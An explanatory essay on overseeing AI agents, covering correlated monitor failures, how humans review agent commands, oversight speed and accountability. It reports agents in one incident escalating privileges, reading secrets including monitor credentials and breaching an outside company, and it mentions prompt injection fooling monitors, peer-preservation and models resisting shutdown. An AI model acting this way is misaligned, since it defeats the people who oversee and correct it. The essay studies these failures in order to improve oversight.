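Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those from other families. The gain was smaller when the solver and checker were more alike. More capable models were worse at checking their own solutions but better at checking those from other families, which is encouraging for pairing two leading models from different families.

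But models from the same developer can count as separate families in this study. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 do, as do versions of a model before and after its final training. A company may therefore get some of the benefit by checking one of its own models with another that is sufficiently different.

In Kim and colleagues' data, how often two models made the same errors was related to both their developers and their accuracy. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. A company that switched to a rival's overseer while upgrading both the overseer and the model it watches could therefore end up with more shared errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the company effect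 was slightly larger than the accuracy effect, 6.6 points against 5, so which effect is larger depends on the models compared.

Models from different companies can also behave almost identically. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

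Whether AI overseers fail together may depend more on what they read than on who made them. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested models that decide whether a company should pay an invoice. Twelve small models from four families each checked the payment against one of three sources of evidence, such as the invoice or the company's own records of its suppliers. False information that reliably led a monitor to approve a fraudulent payment came through one of these sources and affected only the monitors reading that source. A less formal test of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google showed the same pattern.

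Three monitors from three developers that all read the same forged invoice therefore give little more protection than one. In Zanolini's tests, a rule that required approval from monitors reading at least two different sources wrongly blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule was equally safe but blocked 7.4%. The choice of model still affected how often correct payments were rejected, because planted instructions could make the small models of every family reject them, while the leading closed models almost always ignored such instructions.

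Even the source-counting rule failed a planned worst-case test. After one attack, the only models that still approved a correct payment had all read the same source. No rule for combining the twelve models could have been both safe and useful against all the attacks. Adding a conventional program that compared the payment details, and that persuasive text could not affect, solved the problem.

Payments are a favourable case because each one appears in several independent records. The request to clean up old branches has only one authoritative source, the user, so a model from a second developer would have no independent record to read.

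Using an overseer from a different developer offers even less assurance against peer-preservation. Potter and colleagues tested eight models from six companies in two countries, and all eight showed it. A company that relies on a rival's model also has to let that model read its agents' work, which may contain the company's most valuable secrets.

Since neither the developer nor the model family reliably predicts the correlation, a company has to measure it for the overseers it plans to use. It can plant 1,000 known flaws and record which ones each overseer misses. If each misses 100, and 55 of those misses are shared, the correlation r is 0.5. That figure will hold for flaws like the planted ones, but an attacker, or an agent trying to hide something, will look for cases that both overseers miss, where the second adds no protection.

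## What human reviewers catch and miss

Human reviewers probably share fewer blind spots with an agent than another AI model does, but this only helps if they catch a reasonable share of dangerous actions. A test Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests people who approve commands one at a time catch very few.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. In a test environment, the testers approved or rejected an agent's requests as they came up. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the request did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's AI reviewer.

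| | Auto mode stopped it | Auto mode let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Adding human approval of every command to auto mode would have cut the number of dangerous commands missed from 116 to 110, or from 11.0% to 10.4%.

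The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. If their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have stopped 13.6% of them, or about 16. The correlation between the two sets of misses is about 0.09, so the commands the AI model missed were also somewhat harder for people. But people added so little mainly because they caught few commands overall. Even with no correlation, the pair would have missed 100.

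This calculation assumes that people would review commands the same way if an AI check came first. They might read more carefully if the check sent them only suspicious commands, or less carefully if they assumed it had already caught anything serious.

Approval fatigue only partly explains why testers approved most dangerous commands. They stopped about 5% after 50 or more requests, but even early in a session they stopped only about 17%.

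Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad approval, so a programmer guarding months of work might do better. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The published results include miss rates but not how often the testers and auto mode refused harmless commands.

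### Why people approve without reading

Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to take a single action. This low rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, but testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so careful reading is unlikely to explain it.

By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, so they did not see the requests for those commands. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that runs a program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

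Yet users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They usually see a plan once, before the work begins, and judge it against what they want done, which they know well. The testers' 13.6% measures what people catch when software repeatedly interrupts them with single commands, so it does not show that careful review is useless. An engineer who sets aside an hour to examine an important change is doing a different job. The 39% is weaker evidence that people catch danger, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design.

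Some requests give even an attentive reviewer too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request lacked the information needed to judge it, with a few cases in both groups. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the script to run any code it contains.

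Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when short of time. The study therefore cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from beginners. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), they turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to watching the agent work and sometimes stopping it ("on the loop"). The data do not show whether they interrupt the right actions.

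### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database would score 7 for severity. Harmful actions that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

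These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs overall. Users also chose their own mode, and people who work on riskier systems may be more likely to keep manual approval, which would raise that mode's share even if they reviewed well. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence without it.

The software writer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. "Confirmation fatigue is real," he wrote. He added that auto mode would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an evaluation in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three of its models running in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation of that result.

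Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests, using a program that steals data. A human reviewer would probably approve the command too, because it looks like ordinary preparation. His preferred defence is to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which limits the damage no matter who reviews the commands.

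### Programmers who checked and still missed

Other researchers have tested reviewers who had more time and a clearer task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a programming agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and made an error that caused the supplied checks to fail in two others. In the last two, the flaw was silent, meaning the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

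Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent flaws, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them did try to check the code:

| How far participants got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the flaw | 35 |
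| Recognised the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two in different ways. The biggest drop, from 65 to 40, came from checks that had little to do with what could go wrong, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In one task, the program should have subtracted refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. The supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

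The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent flaws and the six beginners fixed 17%, although these groups are small. Experience with AI agents was unrelated to success.

The 39% figure depends heavily on which flaws the researchers chose, since participants fixed 8% of the silent flaws in one task and 75% in another. It may also overstate how well human reviewers do in practice, because four of the six tasks contained an error, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent is nearly always right.

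### How much is automation bias?

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. They also gave the teachers a list of which answers were correct, which made the mark much easier to check. In one version the student had four answers right and deserved 8, and in the other the student had one right and deserved 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the mark, and the rest read that an AI system had.

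When the proposed mark was too low and was attributed to a colleague, teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. Labelling the proposal as coming from an AI widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too high, the AI label made no significant difference. Automation bias therefore explains only a small part of the error. Most of the error occurred whether the proposal was attributed to a colleague or an AI, probably because teachers stayed close to the proposed mark.

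Teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology deferred most to the AI system's harsh mark, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Rigissa Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people interpret strictness as competence.

Human reviewers can make an algorithm's decisions worse. *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* reports three experiments in which 5,798 people each made 20 decisions about financial support for locals and immigrants, with the final say over an algorithm's decisions. They did not reliably correct the algorithm's errors, sometimes added to them, and had a higher error rate than the algorithm. Their political preferences shaped the kind of errors they made.

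This complicates the argument that people are valuable because they make different mistakes from machines. That difference helps when the reviewer can only block an action, since a wrong refusal usually just causes a delay. But a reviewer who can replace the decision with their own adds new mistakes as well as corrections.

People can trust AI too little as well as too much. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. An AI tool alone outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists, but those who had it did no better on average than those who didn't. They gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, so advising them to be more sceptical could have made their performance worse. They also treated the predictions as new evidence, even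 though these were often based on information they had already seen.

### When research strengthens a wrong answer

Extra time does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation to or from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated which answer was correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, knowing that the model was usually, but not always, right. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI.

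Participants were right 74% of the time and GPT-4 75%, so accepting every GPT-4 answer unread would have worked just as well as 16 hours of research per person. A second group, for whom GPT-4 also listed points to investigate, was right 73% of the time.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right, so the research helped somewhat, but it rarely exposed an error. Many participants treated a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One said they had found nothing "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

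The participants were mostly working outside their own fields, and a surgeon checking surgical questions might do better. But earlier evidence that people and AI work well together may be less encouraging than it looks. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult exam questions better than the people or the model could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that shorter ones more often ended in a correct answer. They suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

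A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can outscore both the model and themselves working alone, without any oversight. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70% right on any group of questions. Together they score 40 plus 70% of the remaining 60, or 82, though the person has caught no errors on questions they couldn't already answer. As the model improves, it misses fewer of the questions the person can answer, so the advantage shrinks.

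### Why checking costs more as AI improves

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon explain inattention through incentives. They argue that a firm has to pay people more to check an AI system as the system becomes more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*).

A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose a reviewer's effort in checking one item is worth c, the AI system is wrong with probability p, and a check always finds the error. The firm cannot see whether the reviewer is checking, so it pays a sum R for every result that turns out to be correct. A reviewer who does nothing still earns R whenever the AI system is right. Checking increases their pay only when the system is wrong, so it is worthwhile only if

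p·R > c, or R > c/p.

If a check costs the reviewer $1 in effort, the required payment changes as follows:

| How often the AI system is wrong | Payment needed per correct result |
|---|---|
| One time in 10 | More than $10 |
| One time in 100 | More than $100 |
| One time in 1,000 | More than $1,000 |

The firm pays this on almost every item because almost every result is correct. Heavy fines for missed errors could give the same incentive, but in the model, pay cannot fall below zero. The firm could also pay only for real errors found, at $1,000 each, but the reviewer might then check hundreds of items before earning anything.

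Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that more elaborate schemes have the same problem if pay depends only on whether results are accurate. Under such schemes, the cost of keeping reviewers at work grows without limit as errors become rarer. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational firm may delay adopting better AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps staff alert.

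Claude Code users face a similar trade-off, although nobody pays them to check. If reading a command takes ten seconds and one in a thousand is dangerous, a user reads for nearly three hours to reach each dangerous one. If an AI check has already removed 89% of the dangerous commands, that rises to about 25 hours. Approving commands without reading them may then be sensible, unless a mistake would do more harm than losing 25 hours of work, as the loss of a customer database easily could.

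A user who reads only the commands the AI check has blocked would find dangerous ones much more often. At the error rates Anthropic published in March 2026, and again assuming that one command in a thousand is dangerous, about one block in six would be correct. The user would find a dangerous command for every minute of reading, but would never see the ones the check missed.

There is some direct evidence that better AI makes people try less. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications and gave some of the recruiters algorithmic recommendations. According to Ethan Mollick's summary, quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

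Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If one item in 20 contains a planted error, a bonus of just over $20 makes a check that costs the reviewer $1 worthwhile, however rarely the AI system itself errs. The firm pays about $1 per item in bonuses on average. The planted errors would motivate reviewers and also let the firm measure their miss rate. The scheme only works if reviewers can't recognise the planted items, because otherwise they could check those and ignore the rest.

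### What improves human review

Participants in these experiments improved most clearly after feedback. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent flaws they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but were better at recognising a flaw when the evidence revealed it. Practice may account for some of the gain, because every participant received feedback and so there was no comparison group. Participants still missed about half the flaws and were as confident as before.

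Seeing the agent fail had a much shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the finding is tentative. If it holds, an organisation should spread planted errors throughout its reviewers' work rather than save them for an occasional drill.

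Choosing different reviewers may also help. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures, but also rejected more of the right ones. But scepticism cannot replace knowledge of the subject. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions.

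The evidence on incentives is mixed. In the welfare experiments, rewarding accuracy and giving clearer instructions both reduced errors, but people still made more errors than the algorithm. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a redesigned incentive significantly reduced overreliance on AI among 180 participants. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their reviewers and found no meaningful effect, but the bonus was only 75 pence, and some of the tables may have been too hard.

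Beck and colleagues also found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure for each one. They raised fewer false alarms too, so overall accuracy barely changed, but misses are usually the greater concern when overseeing dangerous actions. An approval screen that accepts "yes" with one click but requires an explanation for "no" discourages objections in the same way.

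General warnings that AI can be wrong have done little to help reviewers. Participants in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues knew that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong and recorded their own view before seeing its answer, yet their final answers were no more accurate than GPT-4's. The experiment had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether recording a view first helped. The AI-written research points clearly did not help. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the points it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In Monash Business School's account of the teacher study, Megalokonomou says people need to learn how and when their judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing training to teach this.

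Changing what reviewers see may work better than urging them to concentrate, though these studies only suggest this and don't report results on it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that each permission request show whether the action can be undone. Knowledge at Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. With the request to clean up old branches, the weak point is predictable, because only the user knows which branches they meant. If the prompt warns that the command will delete branches colleagues share, with no backup, the user can decide whether they meant that, instead of having to work out the danger from the raw command, perhaps after approving fifty harmless ones.

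## How fast can each channel act?

A user who approves a command decides before it runs. A person who responds to alerts starts later, and the agent keeps working until that person stops it. The number of actions it takes in the meantime is

N = r × (n + d + s),

where r is the agent's rate of action, n is the delay in noticing a problem, d is the delay in deciding what to do, and s is the delay in carrying out the stop. An agent that takes 600 actions an hour, or one every six seconds, will take 300 more if the delays add up to 30 minutes. Ten such agents will take 3,000.

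Shortening one delay changes little if another is much longer. In the OpenAI incident where staff took two and a half hours to stop a flagged agent, the monitor had flagged it after only 15 minutes. Instant detection would have shortened the episode by just 9%.

Many of the 300 actions may be harmless, and people can repair the damage from others. But if one in 100 does permanent damage, three will do so during a half-hour delay. During the Hugging Face hack, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working access credentials and posted them on a message board that other agents were reading. Stopping that agent a minute later would not have undone the disclosure. Checking such actions beforehand is much more useful than responding quickly.

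### From seconds to years

An automatic check that catches an action stops it before it runs, so N is zero. After the hack in July 2026, OpenAI ran its auto-review system on records of what the agents had done. In these preliminary tests, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. It was not available during the hack because OpenAI was testing the agents without the safeguards it uses in its products.

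If there is no such check, or it misses something, the next overseer is often a person responding to an alert. At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool warned OpenAI of unusual activity on its internal systems. Staff began stopping the agents' runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, took full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account.

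OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the monitoring it now runs on models' reasoning would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". This is a counterfactual claim by the company that built the monitor and already knew what to look for. It also covers only the delay in noticing a problem, not the delay in acting on it. A security tool had raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Staff traced the activity to agents using a software store as a message board and as a route into the network, but decided not to stop the test. The agents carried on until the store failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were on the public internet again within about a day.

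OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. That allows up to an hour after detection before anyone starts to stop the agent, or 600 actions at the rate in the example. Staff may still take as long as before to understand the incident, but they are expected to pause the activity in the meantime, which will also stop some harmless experiments.

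An outside investigation takes weeks. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August, 44 days after the breach ended. By then, the findings could only help prevent the next incident, and they may soon be out of date even for that. Cotra warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that agents would be "much more capable in six months".

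Laws take years to pass and take effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, as *Regulating AI Agents* recounts. Its requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems will start to apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. Lawmakers drafted the Act before AI agents were in wide use.

Treaties can take longer still. On 15 November 2013, members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to begin discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human control, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2013). Experts held a first, informal meeting in May 2014 (UNODA, *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). On 21 November 2026, thirteen years after the original decision, the convention's 128 members agreed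 to start drafting international rules over the next two years.

The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. Some governments even objected to the word "negotiate", so the countries promised to "elaborate" an instrument instead. They spent almost none of the 13 years identifying the problem. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can delay the rest. Faster analysis would not have removed their disagreement.

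The table applies the formula to each example, assuming one agent that takes 600 actions an hour without a break.

| Means of oversight | Example | Time taken | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Auto-review, if it catches the action | None | 0 |
| Person called in | OpenAI's response on 19 July 2026 | 5 hours 34 minutes | About 3,300 |
| Outside investigation | Report on the Hugging Face hack | 44 days | About 630,000 |
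| Law | Human oversight under the EU's AI Act | 6.6 years | About 35 million |
| Treaty | UN talks on autonomous weapons, so far | 13 years | About 68 million |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to institutions, because a law, once in force, can keep restraining every agent in a market. But the technology changes while people are writing the law. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by the time a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software.

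At that pace, the length of tasks that models can manage would grow a hundredfold in the two years set aside for drafting the weapons rules. The best public models would go from tasks of up to 27 hours to tasks of 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The trend may not last, and a model that succeeds half the time is far from reliable. But even if each doubling took twice as long, the increase would be tenfold. Rules that refer to particular technical abilities could be out of date before they apply. A rule that a person must authorise each attack would stay relevant longer, since it doesn't depend on what the weapon can do.

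In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Institutions can cope with being this slow either by deciding in advance and having machines carry out the decision, or by slowing the AI down.

### Deciding in advance

Stock exchanges use the first method. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 600 points in five minutes, taking its loss for the day to nearly 1,000 points. It regained most of the 600 within about twenty minutes. A joint report by two US regulators traced the crash to a fund's automated program, which was selling $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index in an already nervous market. Other trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them, often to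 one another.

At 2:45 pm, a rule built into the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in those contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. Most individual shares had no comparable protection. Some sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

That June, regulators approved the first reform, a five-minute pause in trading for any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. A system called "limit up-limit down" began to replace it in 2013. It blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Regulators also tightened the rules for halting the whole market. All trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% before the last part of the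 day, and these halts happened four times in March 2020.

People argue for months before settling the thresholds for pausing trading, and a computer then applies them in a fraction of a second. The pause gives traders time to find out what is happening. But fixed rules can misfire. On 24 August 2015, they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds that were hard to price because trading in the shares they held had also stopped.

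Trading halts work partly because a price is a number that everyone can see. No such number shows whether an agent has misread a request to "clean up old branches". But some warning signs in the Hugging Face incident were almost as easy to detect. On 26 June, agents gave themselves two administrator accounts on OpenAI's software store. A rule that halted a test whenever an agent created such an account would have stopped this one 15 days before the breach, without requiring any judgement about the agent's motives.

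OpenAI is now adding tripwires and working on a way to end tests automatically if alerted staff don't respond. Both safeguards have to run where agents can't change them. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### Slowing the AI down

The other method is to reduce r, the agent's rate of action. If an organisation can tolerate N unreviewed actions and its staff take time T to stop an agent, the agent's rate must not exceed N/T. With a tolerance of ten actions and a response time of half an hour, the limit is 20 actions an hour, a thirtieth of the rate in the example. Few companies would accept that limit for all of an agent's work, but more might accept it for deletions and payments alone.

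The same idea applies to the development of new models, where safety researchers and governments are among the overseers who need time. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. In pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, the model learns from an enormous body of text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

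Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The aim is to limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of the six-week training delay for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so later progress is set back by much less than six weeks.

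The waiting periods have larger estimated effects because they apply to one model after another:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are also medians, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. The first row assumes that Anthropic keeps up the wait throughout AI's rapid acceleration of its own development, although so far the company has adopted it only as an experiment. The second row generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

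The forecast's figure of two to three days is a poor measure of whether the delay achieves Anthropic's stated aim. The delay gives its security staff six more weeks to protect the weights before training begins, even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. The forecast does not address whether six weeks is enough, but it does suggest that a one-off delay by one company gives legislators almost no extra time.

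Anthropic would lose more ground to competitors in a longer delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

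Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic speed limit could not provide enough time. Amodei believes careful companies can build AI safely without pausing development. If Lifland is right about the time needed, treaty-makers have to be involved even if they are slow.

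### Which decisions have to be made in seconds?

A five-second trading pause under a fixed rule interrupted the flash crash of May 2010, with no AI system judging what was wrong. Supporters of AI oversight often treat speed as decisive. Kazim, for example, relies on flash crashes to argue that human review comes too late, but the 2010 crash is better evidence for automatic stops than for AI judges.

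A decision has to be quick only if waiting does harm. An organisation can usually pause a command from its own agent while someone reviews it, which only delays the agent, but it can't pause an outside attacker.

| Decision | What happens during the wait | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent may delete shared branches | The agent sits idle | Hours or days |
| Whether to restart a paused test | Researchers lose time | Hours or days |
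| Whether to release a model | Customers wait | Weeks |
| Whether to pause an agent already breaking into a system | The damage spreads | Minutes to hours |
| How to block an outside attack run by AI | The attacker continues | Possibly seconds |

The first three leave time for a person or an institution to act. An AI reviewer may still be the better choice for ordinary commands, because there are so many of them, not because they are urgent. A company that says it must let an AI system approve a deletion within seconds is usually just unwilling to accept a delay.

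Pausing an agent that is already doing damage is more urgent, but as with a training run, an automatic rule or an AI monitor can pause it and leave later decisions to a person. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's data could itself cause damage, so such systems need a safe stopping point as well as a way to stop quickly.

People also need enough time for their involvement to be useful. Liu and Xu's account of meaningful human control includes the ability to make an informed choice "within adequate timeframes". Someone with ten seconds to approve a response to an attack is unlikely to have that ability, so an organisation would do better to let people set the permitted responses beforehand.

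The Hugging Face hack was slow enough for people to intervene. Agents reached the public internet early on 8 July and first extracted internal data from Hugging Face more than three days later. Staff could have prevented the breach if they had received a clear alert and been willing to stop the test. AI monitoring would have helped them notice what the agents were doing.

People may have less time to act in future. Once the agents could run commands on one of Hugging Face's machines, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI's new procedure, which allows up to an hour for notification and review, would fit within that time. If more capable agents needed less than an hour, the pause would have to be automatic, and people would decide only whether to let the agents continue.

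## Who answers when oversight fails?

Suppose nobody pauses an agent in time and a company's customers lose their data. The customers will want an explanation, compensation and assurance that it won't happen again. An AI overseer that missed the danger can't give them most of this, so many people conclude that a person or an organisation must always answer for what an AI overseer does.

### Can an AI overseer answer for itself?

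The argument that only people and organisations can answer for a failure rests on three conditions. Whoever answers must understand the charge well enough to explain what they did. They must be open to sanction if their explanation is bad. And they must have had a choice, since it is unfair to blame someone for what they could not avoid. According to this argument, no AI system meets all three conditions.

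An AI overseer comes closest to meeting the first requirement, explaining its decision. If someone asks a model why it let an agent delete the shared branches, it will answer fluently but may not give the real cause. The copy that replies may not remember the decision and may have to infer a reason from the log, as a stranger would. People also misreport their own reasons, so the difference is one of degree.

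Sanctions are the clearest obstacle to holding an AI overseer accountable. It owns nothing, so it can't compensate anyone. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off, but that is closer to a repair than a penalty. Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, so threatening a model may change its behavior, but this doesn't show that it has anything to lose.

One objection is that courts fine companies, which have no feelings either. They can do so because a company has money, and because its owners and managers are worse off after a fine and can change what the company does next. A legislature could give an AI system money too. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they caused. Money set aside for an AI system could compensate victims, but it would do little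 to prevent the next failure if the arrangement also freed the developer, the party able to improve the system, from paying.

Whether an AI overseer has a choice depends on how choice is defined. Auto mode's reviewer can block a command or let it through, and it responds to reasons, which is part of what Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility requires. The theory also requires that the decision-making process be the agent's own. The case that a model meets this condition is weak, because its developer shaped the process in training. Philosophers disagree about such cases, but the argument doesn't depend on this condition, because an AI overseer's failure to meet the sanction condition is enough.

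The argument therefore shows that someone else must answer for an AI overseer's mistakes, not that AI systems shouldn't oversee. Employers already answer for much of what their employees do at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. The developer of an AI overseer, or the organisation that uses it, could answer for it in the same way.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias doubted that it is always fair to hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible for what it does. People usually hold the operator responsible because the operator knows what the machine will do and can control it. If the machine doesn't work as its manual describes, responsibility passes to the manufacturer. But a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that its manufacturer could not predict and its operator could not control. Matthias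 concluded that neither can fairly be blamed, and since the machine can't be blamed either, nobody is responsible.

Today's language models do most of their learning before release, but the problem is similar because developers train them instead of programming their behaviour line by line.

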